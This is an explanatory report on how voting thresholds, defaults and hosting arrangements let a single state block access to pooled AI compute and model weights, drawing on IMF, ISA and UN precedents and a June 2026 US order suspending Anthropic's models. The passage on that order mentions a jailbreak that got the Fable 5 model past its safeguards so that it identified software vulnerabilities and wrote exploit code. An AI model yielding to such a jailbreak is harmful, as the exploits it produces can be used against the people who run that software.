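# Voting and release rules that stop one state from blocking access to shared AI compute and model weights

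## How one state can cut others off from shared AI

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large amounts of computing power, and most states have too little to build them alone. Researchers have therefore proposed that groups of states pool their computing power, or develop AI models together and share the results. Each group must make supply decisions about whether a member gets, or keeps, access to the shared computing power or models. The voting rule determines whether one member can veto those decisions. The rules may grant a veto explicitly, or a large member may hold enough votes to block a decision alone.

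A state can also stop supply without winning a vote if the data centre is on its territory or the company that runs the model has to obey its export law. This gives the state an effective veto, which a better voting rule alone does not remove.

### What states might share

States could share computing time, meaning hours on specialised chips in a data centre that the user does not have to own or host. A state can use this time to train its own models, but only while the operator keeps allotting it.

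States could also share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A supplier cannot easily recall weights that a member has already copied, although it can withhold the next version, and a licence may restrict how the member uses the current one. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the supplier's machines and users send requests over the internet, so the supplier can cut off access within hours.

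*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, leaves the founding members of a future partnership to decide how to share their models. They might license the models, run them centrally and give each other access, release them openly, or combine these approaches. A copy of the weights gives a state the most durable protection against a cut-off, and hosted access gives the least. But a state that holds the weights is still exposed if it rents foreign chips to run them.

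### Why a member wants assurance

According to the memo, mid-sized economies that adopt American or Chinese AI systems become dependent on the supplying state, which can restrict service, withhold the best capabilities or cut them off altogether. If they limit their use of AI to avoid this dependence, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

Pooling is attractive because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several states can split one bill. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. These are extrapolations from past growth rates, and some other forecasts in their memo's notes are much higher.

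A state that puts its money, chips and researchers into a pool has less left for its own AI programme, which may be gone after a few years. The state now depends on the pool's supply decisions instead of on a foreign supplier. If the pool cuts it off, it cannot use a model it helped pay for.

The memo promises members guaranteed access and argues that states with differing interests would find it hard to sustain a blanket refusal to share. That is plausible for a refusal aimed at everyone, but it offers less reassurance to a single member that has fallen out with the others. Differing interests can even prevent access where every release needs broad agreement, because one dissenting government may be enough to stop a release.

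### Where the computing power is

Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures come from the research group Epoch AI and are for May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same two shares for a dataset of 500 machines, so they are shares of the known large systems, not of every chip in the world. Their memo also lists computing power for October 2025 equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined.

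Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate that by October 2026, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. This estimate relies on customs and production data, so the difference from the earlier 75% for the United States probably reflects method rather than an American decline. The US share is similar when measured by electricity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) places 67% of the AI data-centre capacity identified for 2024 in the United States and projects 73% for 2030.

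A government can cut off access by acting on machines inside its borders or on companies under its law, so both the location and the ownership of computing power matter. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The Oxford memo therefore advises a partnership to avoid, as far as it can, computing power that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign firms. European members would find this expensive because they start with a share of only around 5%.

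### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 a single US government order cut foreign users off from two AI models belonging to Anthropic, an American company. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had given it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. On 2 June the company extended this programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

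European institutions were close to getting access at that point. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access. Some later accounts don't clearly separate the offer from actual access. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says that ENISA and NATO received Mythos 5 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released that model.

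Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

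The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used the technique to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

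Anthropic disputed that this justified the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, some from other developers, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former official of the same administration, calling the order "cartoonish", and the security researcher Peter Girnus arguing that a firm that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Foreign users lost access regardless of whether the order was justified.

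The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

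Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government had approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and at the end of that month Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its wider group of domestic and foreign partners. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

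One government department wrote to one company. No multilateral body took part, and no state voted. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates official, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* that trusted partners should be part of the process instead of having controls imposed on them.

A pool that hosted its model with an American company would be exposed to the same kind of order as Fable 5, whatever its members had agreed about voting. The episode did not test any pool's rules, however, because Fable 5 was a commercial product and its foreign users had no share in owning or governing it.

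### Making rules, releasing supply and stopping it

A pool would do better to separate three kinds of decision that discussions of who controls AI often conflate. Rule-making sets conditions for all future cases, such as Anthropic's requirement that every new partner meet its security standards. A release decision starts supply to a particular recipient, as the approval of 26 June did for a set of American organisations. A stopping decision ends supply already under way, as the Commerce Department ordered on 12 June.

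A veto can block or protect access, depending on which of these decisions it covers. A member that can veto release can keep another member from ever receiving the model, while one that can veto a decision to stop supply can protect its own access and its allies' even if every other member of the pool wants to cut them off. Abolishing every veto might therefore leave some members easier to cut off than before.

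A majority that cannot stop supply to a member directly might do so less visibly, by adopting a new security requirement that only that member fails to meet. A veto over rule changes guards against this but also makes bad rules hard to fix.

Lifting a stop on a model does not release it to those who never had it. The American controls on both models ended on 30 June, but ENISA, which had never had Mythos 5, still needed someone to decide to give it access. The order can explain only part of ENISA's wait, since the EU and Anthropic also had to agree on secure arrangements.

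### The default

Members of a pool will sometimes fail to decide because they disagree, postpone the vote, or fall short of the required majority. The default is what happens to supply in that case.

Suppose a pool allots computing time by the quarter. If every allotment needs a new vote, a state that can block the vote can cut others off by withholding its consent. If each allotment instead continues until the members vote to end it, everyone keeps their computing time during a deadlock, and the same state can only block attempts to end access. The two pools have the same members and votes, and differ only in what happens when the members fail to agree.

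ENISA's experience shows how long a default of no supply can delay access. The agency had no access during the talks, and The Next Web puts the wait at more than three months from the agreement in principle in June. By contrast, it got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release. Users of Fable 5 had access by default until the directive reversed this. From 12 June they had no access unless the Commerce Department acted again.

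A newer American measure applies the same logic to computing time. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that counts remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. According to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip analysts of that name, Chinese companies can no longer rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad without a licence, and the deadline for getting one or cutting access is 17 February 2027. If officials have not granted a licence by then, access ends without any further decision against the customer.

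Continuing supply by default also carries a risk, because a member that misuses the model keeps its access until enough other members vote to end it. If the model can find and exploit software flaws, a few weeks of delay could allow serious damage. The right default for a pool depends on whether its members are more worried about wrongly cutting off a member or about supplying one that misuses the model.

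Older international bodies have had to settle such questions for goods other than AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to member countries that run short of foreign currency, mostly from money its members subscribe. Its executive board must approve each loan, and a country's votes on the board depend mainly on the size of its subscription.

Intelsat began in 1964 under American leadership. It owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites for its member states until it became a private company in 2001. The United States was its largest investor, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 included a voting rule meant to keep the largest member from blocking decisions alone.

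The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency of the United Nations system, keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose supply of reactor fuel breaks down. Its board set the release conditions in advance, so a state that meets them does not have to win a new political vote during a crisis.

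## How to tell whether a member can block

A pool that follows the IMF or Intelsat will give its largest contributors the most votes. One of them can block a decision if subtracting its votes from the total leaves fewer than the number needed to approve it.

### The blocking test

The standard model of such a body is a weighted voting game. Each member *i* has a weight wᵢ, its number of votes, and the weights add up to W. A proposal passes if its supporters together have at least q votes, where q is the threshold. Any set of members with at least q votes is a winning coalition, whether or not they have agreed to act together.

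Suppose member *i* votes no. The proposal does best if every other member votes yes, which gives it W − wᵢ votes. If that is less than q, the proposal fails whatever the others do. If it is q or more, the others can pass the proposal on their own. Member *i* therefore has a veto exactly when

W − wᵢ < q.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) uses an equivalent definition that also works where votes have no weights: a member can veto a proposal if every winning coalition includes that member. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) define a veto player in the European Union's Council of Ministers the same way.

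The test also works for groups. Members who refuse together can block if W minus their combined votes is less than q.

The United Nations Security Council is a useful check because its rules give five permanent members a veto by name. A measure needs nine yes votes out of 15, including those of all five. The Mathematics Democracy Institute shows that this is the same as a weighted game in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the other ten has 1, and a measure needs 39 of the 45 votes. Without one permanent member, 38 votes remain, which is too few, but without one elected member, 44 remain, which is enough. Any seven elected members can also block a measure, since only 38 votes remain without them, although this power is not written in the rules.

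A permanent member of the real Council can abstain without blocking, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004) point out in *Voting Power Measurement*. The weighted version can't represent this because it allows only yes and no votes.

The wording of the threshold also matters, because "at least 60 votes" and "more than 60 votes" differ by one vote, which can be enough to create a veto. A rule may also set the threshold as a share of votes cast instead of all votes, as the IMF does according to *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002). W is then the number of votes cast at that meeting, so a member can gain a temporary veto because others are absent.

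### The nine-member pool

In an example pool of 100 votes, member A has 40 and the other eight members have 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3, for a combined 60.

A can block a proposal alone if the threshold is above 60 votes, because the other eight members have only 60 between them. A therefore has a veto under a two-thirds rule, which requires 67 votes, but not under a simple majority, which requires 51.

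| Threshold | Votes needed to block | Members with a veto | Fewest members who can block without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | none | 6 |
| 60 | 41 | none | 5 |
| 61 | 40 | A | 5 |
| 67 | 34 | A | 4 |
| 85 | 16 | A | 2 |
| 89 | 12 | A and the 12-vote member | 1 |
| 98 | 3 | all nine | 1 |

At a threshold of 85, no other member can block alone, because 88 votes remain without the 12-vote member. But 12 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight can block. The 12-vote member can block with any partner except the smallest, and the members with 9 and 7 votes can also block together.

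A threshold high enough to give A a veto therefore makes it easier for small groups to block what A wants. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, raised this objection in 1943 to an American proposal for a four-fifths majority. Leech quotes his warning that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to block them.

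The table also shows that a member without a veto may need little help to block a proposal. At a threshold of 60, A has no veto, but the others can pass a proposal against it only if all eight agree, so A needs just one ally, even the member with 3 votes. At a threshold of 51, A needs allies with 10 votes between them. A pool that wants to keep A from blocking in practice should therefore set its threshold well below 60.

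Absences narrow the margin further. Suppose the pool requires more than half of the votes cast, and the 12-vote and 8-vote members miss a meeting. Members cast 80 votes, of which A has 40 and the six others have 40. The six need 41 to pass a proposal without A, so A can block it. Counting the threshold against all 100 votes would not help, because every absence would then count as a no and the six would need 51 votes.

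### Preventing a decision and bringing one about

A member with a veto may still be unable to pass a proposal alone. At a threshold of 67 votes, member A can block every proposal but needs 27 votes from other members to pass one.

A member has a controlling share if it can pass a proposal alone, meaning wᵢ ≥ q. If A had 52 votes instead of 40, it would have both a controlling and a blocking share at a simple majority, because it could pass any proposal alone and the others would have only 48 votes. At a threshold of 67, A could still block proposals with 52 votes but could not pass them alone. When the threshold is more than half of all votes, every controlling share is also a blocking share, because the other members together have less than half.

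A state with only a blocking share can cut off another member if supply needs a fresh vote, but if supply continues by default, the state needs a controlling share or allies to do so.

Two members can also deadlock a pool without either controlling it. If the threshold is 51, A and the 10-vote member have 50 votes together and the other seven members have 50, so neither group can pass anything alone.

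The sociologist James Coleman quantified this distinction. His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, final version 1971) analysed a member's power to initiate action, its power to prevent action, and the power of the whole body to act. All three start from a list of every possible combination of yes and no votes. With nine members there are 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

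The body's power to act is the proportion of possible combinations of yes and no votes in which the proposal passes. A member's power to prevent action is the proportion of passing combinations in which it could defeat the proposal by switching from yes to no. Its power to initiate action is the proportion of failing combinations in which it could make the proposal pass by switching from no to yes.

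In the nine-member pool, 254 of the 512 combinations pass at a threshold of 51. A could defeat the proposal in 236 of those 254, so its power to prevent is 93%. Its power to initiate is 91%. At a threshold of 67, A's power to prevent rises to 100%, but its power to initiate falls to 45%. At 85, its power to prevent stays at 100% and its power to initiate falls below 6%.

Leech found the same pattern when he applied Coleman's measures to the IMF's Board of Governors, using 1999 voting weights. The United States held 17.55% of the votes. At a 50% threshold, its power to prevent action and its power to initiate action were both 76%. At 60%, they were 98% and 28%. At 75%, its power to initiate action was 0.6%, as was the whole board's power to act. Leech concluded that the United States would gain influence by giving up special majorities, even though it would lose its veto.

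That advice suits a member that mostly wants the body to act. A state might reasonably prefer the veto if it mainly wants to keep a dangerous model from being released, or if it expects the other members to vote against its interests.

### The Banzhaf index

Most studies of weighted voting measure each member's power with a single number, most commonly the Banzhaf index. The British scientist Lionel Penrose published the underlying idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at it independently in 1965.

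A member is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. To find the index, count the winning coalitions in which each member is critical, then express each member's count as a percentage of the sum of all members' counts.

In a smaller pool, members X, Y and Z have 40, 35 and 25 votes. At a threshold of 51, any two can win. Each member is critical in both of its pairs, and nobody is critical when all three vote yes. Each member is therefore critical in two of the six cases counted, which gives it an index of one third.

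If the threshold rises to 61, Y and Z can no longer win without X, because together they have 60 votes. X is critical in its pair with Y, in its pair with Z and in the full group, while Y and Z are each critical only in the pair with X. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so X has 60% of the power and the others have 20% each.

At a threshold of 76, a vote passes only if all three members agree. Each member is critical once, so the index is again one third for each. X has a veto at 76 but not at 51, and its index is the same at both thresholds, so the index alone does not show which rule lets X cut the others off.

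### Petróczy's study of the IMF

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) is the most recent large application of the Banzhaf index. Changing the votes of the IMF's 191 members is politically difficult, so Petróczy looked for the threshold at which the existing votes would produce the intended distribution of power. Petróczy calculated every member's index on the Board of Governors at each threshold from 50% to 87% and compared it with the member's share of the votes.

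Members' power indices match their shares of the votes best at a threshold of 58 or 59%, depending on how one measures the distance between them. At 58%, no member's index differs from its share by a factor of more than about 1.03. However, only 26% of all possible combinations of votes would pass a proposal at that threshold, compared with about half at a simple majority.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF. Its measured power falls steeply as the voting threshold rises, from 23.26% at a 50% threshold to 16.93% at 58% and 2.90% at the 85% threshold that the IMF requires for some major decisions.

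Under the blocking test, the United States has a veto at only one of the three thresholds, 85%. All the other members together have 83.51% of the votes, which is enough to pass a proposal without the United States at 50% or 58%, but not at 85%. Yet its share of power is lowest at 85%. Japan, China and Germany also score 2.90% at that threshold, though none has much more than 6% of the votes and none can block alone.

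### Why the index is the wrong measure of a veto

The index is a share, so a member's score also depends on the other members' power, which changes with the threshold. When the threshold is so high that nearly every member is critical in the few coalitions that can still win, the counts become more equal and the largest member's share shrinks. In the nine-member pool, this happens at the same threshold that gives A its veto.

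| Threshold | Does A have a veto? | Combinations that pass | A's power to prevent | A's power to initiate | A's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | no | 50% | 93% | 91% | 67% |
| 60 | no | 41% | 99% | 69% | 52% |
| 61 | yes | 40% | 100% | 66% | 51% |
| 67 | yes | 31% | 100% | 45% | 38% |
| 85 | yes | 5% | 100% | 6% | 18% |

Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to conclude that a member has more power under the rule that gives it the higher index. Leech makes the same point and compares thresholds using absolute measures, such as Coleman's.

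The absolute version of the measure, which is not divided into shares, has the same problem. It is the proportion of possible combinations of the other members' votes in which a member's own vote decides the outcome. For A, this falls from 81% at a threshold of 60 to 79% at 61, even though A gains a veto at 61. Abizadeh and Vetta tested the absolute version against five conditions that they think a measure of power should meet when some members can block, and it failed four. For example, they argue that when three members must all agree, each should have at least a third of a dictator's power, because the three can together do anything. The absolute version gives each a quarter. Abizadeh and Vetta's own alternative, the Recursive Measure, meets all five conditions, though they also chose the conditions.

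Coleman's "power to prevent" index comes closest to what a pool needs, because it equals exactly 100% only when a member has a veto. But it gets very near 100% at thresholds well below the one that gives the member a veto. In Leech's table, the American figure rounds to 100% at a threshold of 80%, even though the other members had 82.45% of the votes and could have passed a decision without the United States.

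All these measures give equal weight to every combination of votes, as if each member tossed a coin. With 178 members, this makes a vote of 177 in favor and one against extremely unlikely. But a dispute over cutting off access may produce that vote, with one government refusing to release a model that every other member wants released. The blocking test checks that case directly.

Power indices are still useful for other questions, such as whether votes broadly reflect contributions. Leech argues that formal voting strength shapes bargaining even in bodies that rarely vote, because everyone knows how a vote would turn out. Coleman cautions that power under the rules is no basis for predicting behaviour, though it can help. The blocking test has the same limit, because it identifies which members could refuse but doesn't predict whether they will.

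### The cost of a higher threshold

A low voting threshold can keep one state from cutting off the rest, but it also gives members more reason to fear being outvoted. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

*The Calculus of Consent* describes a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person expects two kinds of costs. External costs are the harm from decisions that others take against the person's interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, where anyone can refuse. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

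The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise fastest as the voting rule approaches unanimity. When a proposal needs every member's vote, each member can hold out for a larger share of the benefit, and Buchanan and Tullock expect stubborn members to do best. If it needs only some of the members, its supporters can replace one who asks for too much with another. In the nine-member pool, A can hold out this way at any threshold above 60, while the others remain replaceable until the threshold passes 88.

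This reasoning supports different thresholds for different decisions, though it doesn't favour a simple majority over, say, 55 or 65%. People should want broader agreement when a decision could take away rights they already have, because the possible harm is greater. For a pool, that suggests a higher threshold for ending a member's access than for routine allotments of computing time.

The model is of limited use here because it counts people equally and assumes that no one can predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say that the model has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one already has the upper hand. A knows from the start that it will have 40 votes, and its likely allies may be obvious to everyone. A therefore has good reason to insist on a threshold of at least 61, and the others have equally good reason to refuse.

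A high threshold also protects a member only against decisions it opposes. A member that needs a yes vote to receive computing time loses when the proposal fails, even though nobody has outvoted it. Buchanan and Tullock count agreements that never happen as part of their decision costs. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae made both kinds of loss explicit. According to Felsenthal and Machover, he looked for the rule that minimized the chance that a member would support a proposal that failed or oppose one that passed.

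If every combination of votes is equally likely, the outcome matches the vote of the pool's 12-vote member 54% of the time at a threshold of 51, 61% at 67 and 54% at 85. Of these three thresholds, 67 gives that member the most influence, but A has a veto at both 67 and 85. A rule that gives smaller members more influence over decisions in general can therefore still allow the largest member to cut them off.

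## Unanimity, consensus and the case for keeping a veto

If the pool needs every member's consent to act, a majority cannot outvote a small member. But the same rule gives every other member a veto, however few votes it has. Organisations define consent differently, and only some definitions let one state stop supply.

### Unanimity, consensus and abstention

Under strict unanimity, every member has to vote yes, so a state can block a proposal by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Some treaties relax this rule. The founding convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, requires all members to agree, but a member that abstains does not block the decision. The decision then applies to every member except the one that abstained.

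Consensus usually involves no vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and the proposal passes if nobody does. A government can therefore let through a measure it dislikes without supporting it. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) calls consensus "a type of informal unanimity" because a single dissenter can force a formal vote.

If the rules provide for a vote when a member objects, the objection only sends the question to that vote, and the threshold determines whether the objector can block. If they don't, the objection is a veto. In March 2011 Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to block the alliance's planning for the air campaign over Libya, which France, Britain and the United States had already begun outside NATO. Under the looser rule in the International Renewable Energy Agency's 2009 statute, consensus is reached if no more than two members object,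 so no member has a veto.

Suppose the nine-member pool must take a new decision each quarter to release computing time, and everyone except the 3-vote member is in favour.

| Rule for releasing supply | The 3-vote member objects | It abstains | It stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes from every member | no release | no release | no release |
| Unanimity of the votes cast | no release | release | release |
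| Consensus, with no vote to follow | no release | release | release |
| Consensus, then a vote needing 67 of 100 | release | release | release |
| Consensus unless three or more object | release | release | release |

Under the first three rules, a member with 3% of the votes can cut off the other eight, including member A, which has 40%. If the members vote on one schedule for the whole pool, a member that blocks it loses its own computing time too, which may deter it. If they vote on each allotment separately, that member can approve its own and refuse everyone else's, although any of them can retaliate. The fourth rule removes the small member's veto but keeps A's.

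Unanimity also blocks many allotments when nobody is trying to cut anyone off. If each of the nine members independently supports 95% of allotments, all nine agree on only 63% of them. If it takes three objections to block an allotment, 99% go through. Governments don't decide independently, and allies often object together, so the real gap between the two rules would probably be smaller.

### How common each rule is

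Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought's informal research note *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) breaks these down as about 45% majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Blake and Payton have no separate category for consensus.

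Small organisations choose unanimity more often. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, a body with five founding members has a roughly even chance of adopting it. With 15 founders the chance is about one in four, and with more than 40 it is close to zero. A focus on security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds are 76 points more likely to adopt weighted voting. An AI pool could be small, security-sensitive and funded by unequal contributions, so the precedents don't favour a single rule.

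These figures understate how many organisations contain a veto. Blake and Payton recorded one rule for each organisation, the one its highest body used for ordinary policy decisions, and left out special rules, such as those for admitting new members. Some of the bodies with weighted voting also give their largest member a veto. The data cover only organisations that states created, so they omit negotiations that failed because a state wanted a veto and didn't get one.

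### Protection against exploitation

The first argument for a veto is that a state may refuse to join if it expects to be outvoted. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, share Buchanan and Tullock's concern about being outvoted, and add that a majority may take from the minority even when the losers lose more than the winners gain. For example, if Member A contributes 40% of the pool's chips and decisions require 51% of the vote, the other members could allot nearly all the computing time to themselves.

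Australia bargained on this basis when it helped found the International Bauxite Association, a body of countries that mine aluminium ore. It was the only developed country among the founders, and according to Blake and Payton the others accepted unanimity to secure its membership.

The Baruch Plan is a harder case. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls worked. Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so a permanent member of the Security Council could not have used its veto to shield itself or an ally from punishment.

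The Soviet Union defended the veto and wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs before they agreed on controls. That December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work.

The Soviet government had good reason to expect to lose most votes at the United Nations in 1946, so its refusal fits the argument, but it does not show that the veto clause made the plan fail. Soviet leaders also objected to inspections and to an American monopoly in the meantime, and they were building their own bomb. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier American version, thought the clause on punishment added nothing and would guarantee a Soviet refusal.

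The right to leave can also protect states from exploitation. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often where members decide by weighted or majority vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states. In an AI pool, it would give little protection to a member that could not take its chips back or keep a copy of the model weights.

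### Compliance with decisions

Supporters of a veto also argue that governments are more likely to carry out decisions they accepted. Zamora argues that voting procedures directly affect whether members comply with the results. Blake and Payton call decisions under unanimity self-enforcing, since a government that meant to disobey would have blocked the measure. They add that this effect can weaken over time, because if governments' interests change, one satisfied member can prevent the rest from revising a commitment they no longer want to keep.

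This is mostly theory, as neither work measures compliance, but Zamora gives one example. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to create a Capital Development Fund under their own control. The fund failed, partly because rich countries disliked the voting structure and withheld their money.

The fund's failure shows that a majority can't easily make a government pay, but not that a contributor needs a veto over each grant. A government can refuse to hand over money, chips or a model, so the majority gains little by outvoting it on a decision that requires it to do so. If the pool is allotting time on machines it already runs, an outvoted member has nothing to hand over, though it may still be able to interfere if the machines are on its territory. The compliance argument for a veto is therefore much stronger for a member's own contribution than for another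 member's supply.

### The option of staying out

A state that can do well alone can demand more for joining. In Blake and Payton's model, having a major power among an organization's founders raises the probability of weighted voting by 8 percentage points, far less than the organization being a bank or fund does. Weighted voting need not include a veto, so these statistics support the claim that important contributors get extra influence, but they are weak evidence that such states insist on being able to block decisions alone.

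The International Seabed Authority is a better test because the most powerful state, the United States, did stay out. The authority licenses mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The parties to the convention are 169 states and the European Union (International Seabed Authority, 2025), but not the United States.

Countries disputed blocking power from the start. Zamora reports that in 1979 rich countries wanted a few negative votes to be enough to stop a decision of the authority's 36-member Council, while developing countries wanted to require more. In 1982 the United States declined to sign the finished convention, partly because of the voting rules. It also opposed limits on production, compulsory transfer of mining technology and a duty to help finance the authority's own mining company. President Reagan also objected that a later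 conference could amend the mining rules and bind the United States without its consent.

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) rewrote this part of the convention. Council members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any of the Council's four chambers can block them. One chamber has four large economies, with a seat reserved for the United States. Another has four leading investors in seabed mining, a third has four exporters of the same minerals, and the last has the Council's other developing countries.

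The table shows what the United States would need in order to block each kind of decision if it joined and every Council member voted.

| Decision | Rule | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Mining regulations, sharing of revenue, amendments to the mining regime | consensus | its own objection |
| Budget and other financial matters | recommendation of a finance committee that works by consensus | its own objection, while it is one of the five largest contributors |
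| Most other matters of substance | two-thirds of the Council, with no chamber's majority opposed | two allies in its own chamber, or 12 across the Council |
| A mining plan that the authority's technical commission recommends | approved unless the Council rejects it | two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber |

The United States would thus have a veto over new rules and money, but it could not by itself stop another country's mining plan once the commission had recommended it. Such plans are approved by default, much as World Trade Organization members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them reject it.

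In a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), President Clinton told the Senate that the new agreement met the American objections. The State Department's report in the same document described American influence over future decisions as "adequate". The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, which Forethought leaves out when it attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. The obstacle since then has been the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat it.

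Some opponents do cite the missing veto. UNCLOS Debate's *The United States' permanent seat on ISA does not amount for much* gives the argument that one vote on the Council could not protect an American company, because two-thirds of the members could refuse its plan. That overlooks the fact that refusal also requires a majority in every chamber. If the commission had recommended the plan, the United States and one ally could prevent refusal by splitting their chamber two against two. Protection would be weaker for a plan the commission had not recommended.

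Other objections have nothing to do with voting. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* criticizes the fees and royalties that the authority would pass on to developing countries, and a veto over individual licences would not remove those. Posner and Sykes find the American refusal to join puzzling, since all countries benefit from orderly mining. They suggest that the United States could wait for better terms because mining was not yet profitable. In April 2025 President Trump moved toward mining outside the convention by ordering officials to speed up permits for international waters under a 1980 American law.

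### A veto over one's own obligations

These arguments justify a veto over only some decisions. A pool could require a member's consent to any amendment, new obligation or increase in its contribution without letting that member block others' access to computing time or models. Suppose A commits a fixed number of chips for five years. The others could not make A supply more chips or extend the term, but A could not block the 3-vote member's computing hours during those five years.

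This limits A's potential loss from joining to roughly what it agreed to contribute. It also avoids relying on A to carry out new duties it voted against. It does less to attract a state that values control over who gets the technology. A may want a veto because it fears that another member will misuse or leak a model, a reason that advocates of vetoes over AI chips also give. Consent over its own contribution would not remove that fear, so the pool would need security conditions that A trusts.

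Members could also argue about what counts as a new obligation. If A agreed in 2027 to share the pool's models, it might say in 2029 that a far more capable model falls outside the agreement. The founding text would have to specify whether the commitment covers later models. A can also refuse to renew when its five years end. A member with 40% of the chips could then greatly reduce everyone's supply without casting a vote, though the others would have had time to prepare.

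ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, already divides decisions in a similar way. Matters such as the budget, changes to cost sharing, new members and amendments require unanimity, while the Council can settle others by weighted vote. Forethought puts the European Union's share of the votes at 45.6% and those of the other members (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) at 9.1% each, in line with their contributions. The European Union can therefore block a weighted vote alone only if the threshold is above about 54%.

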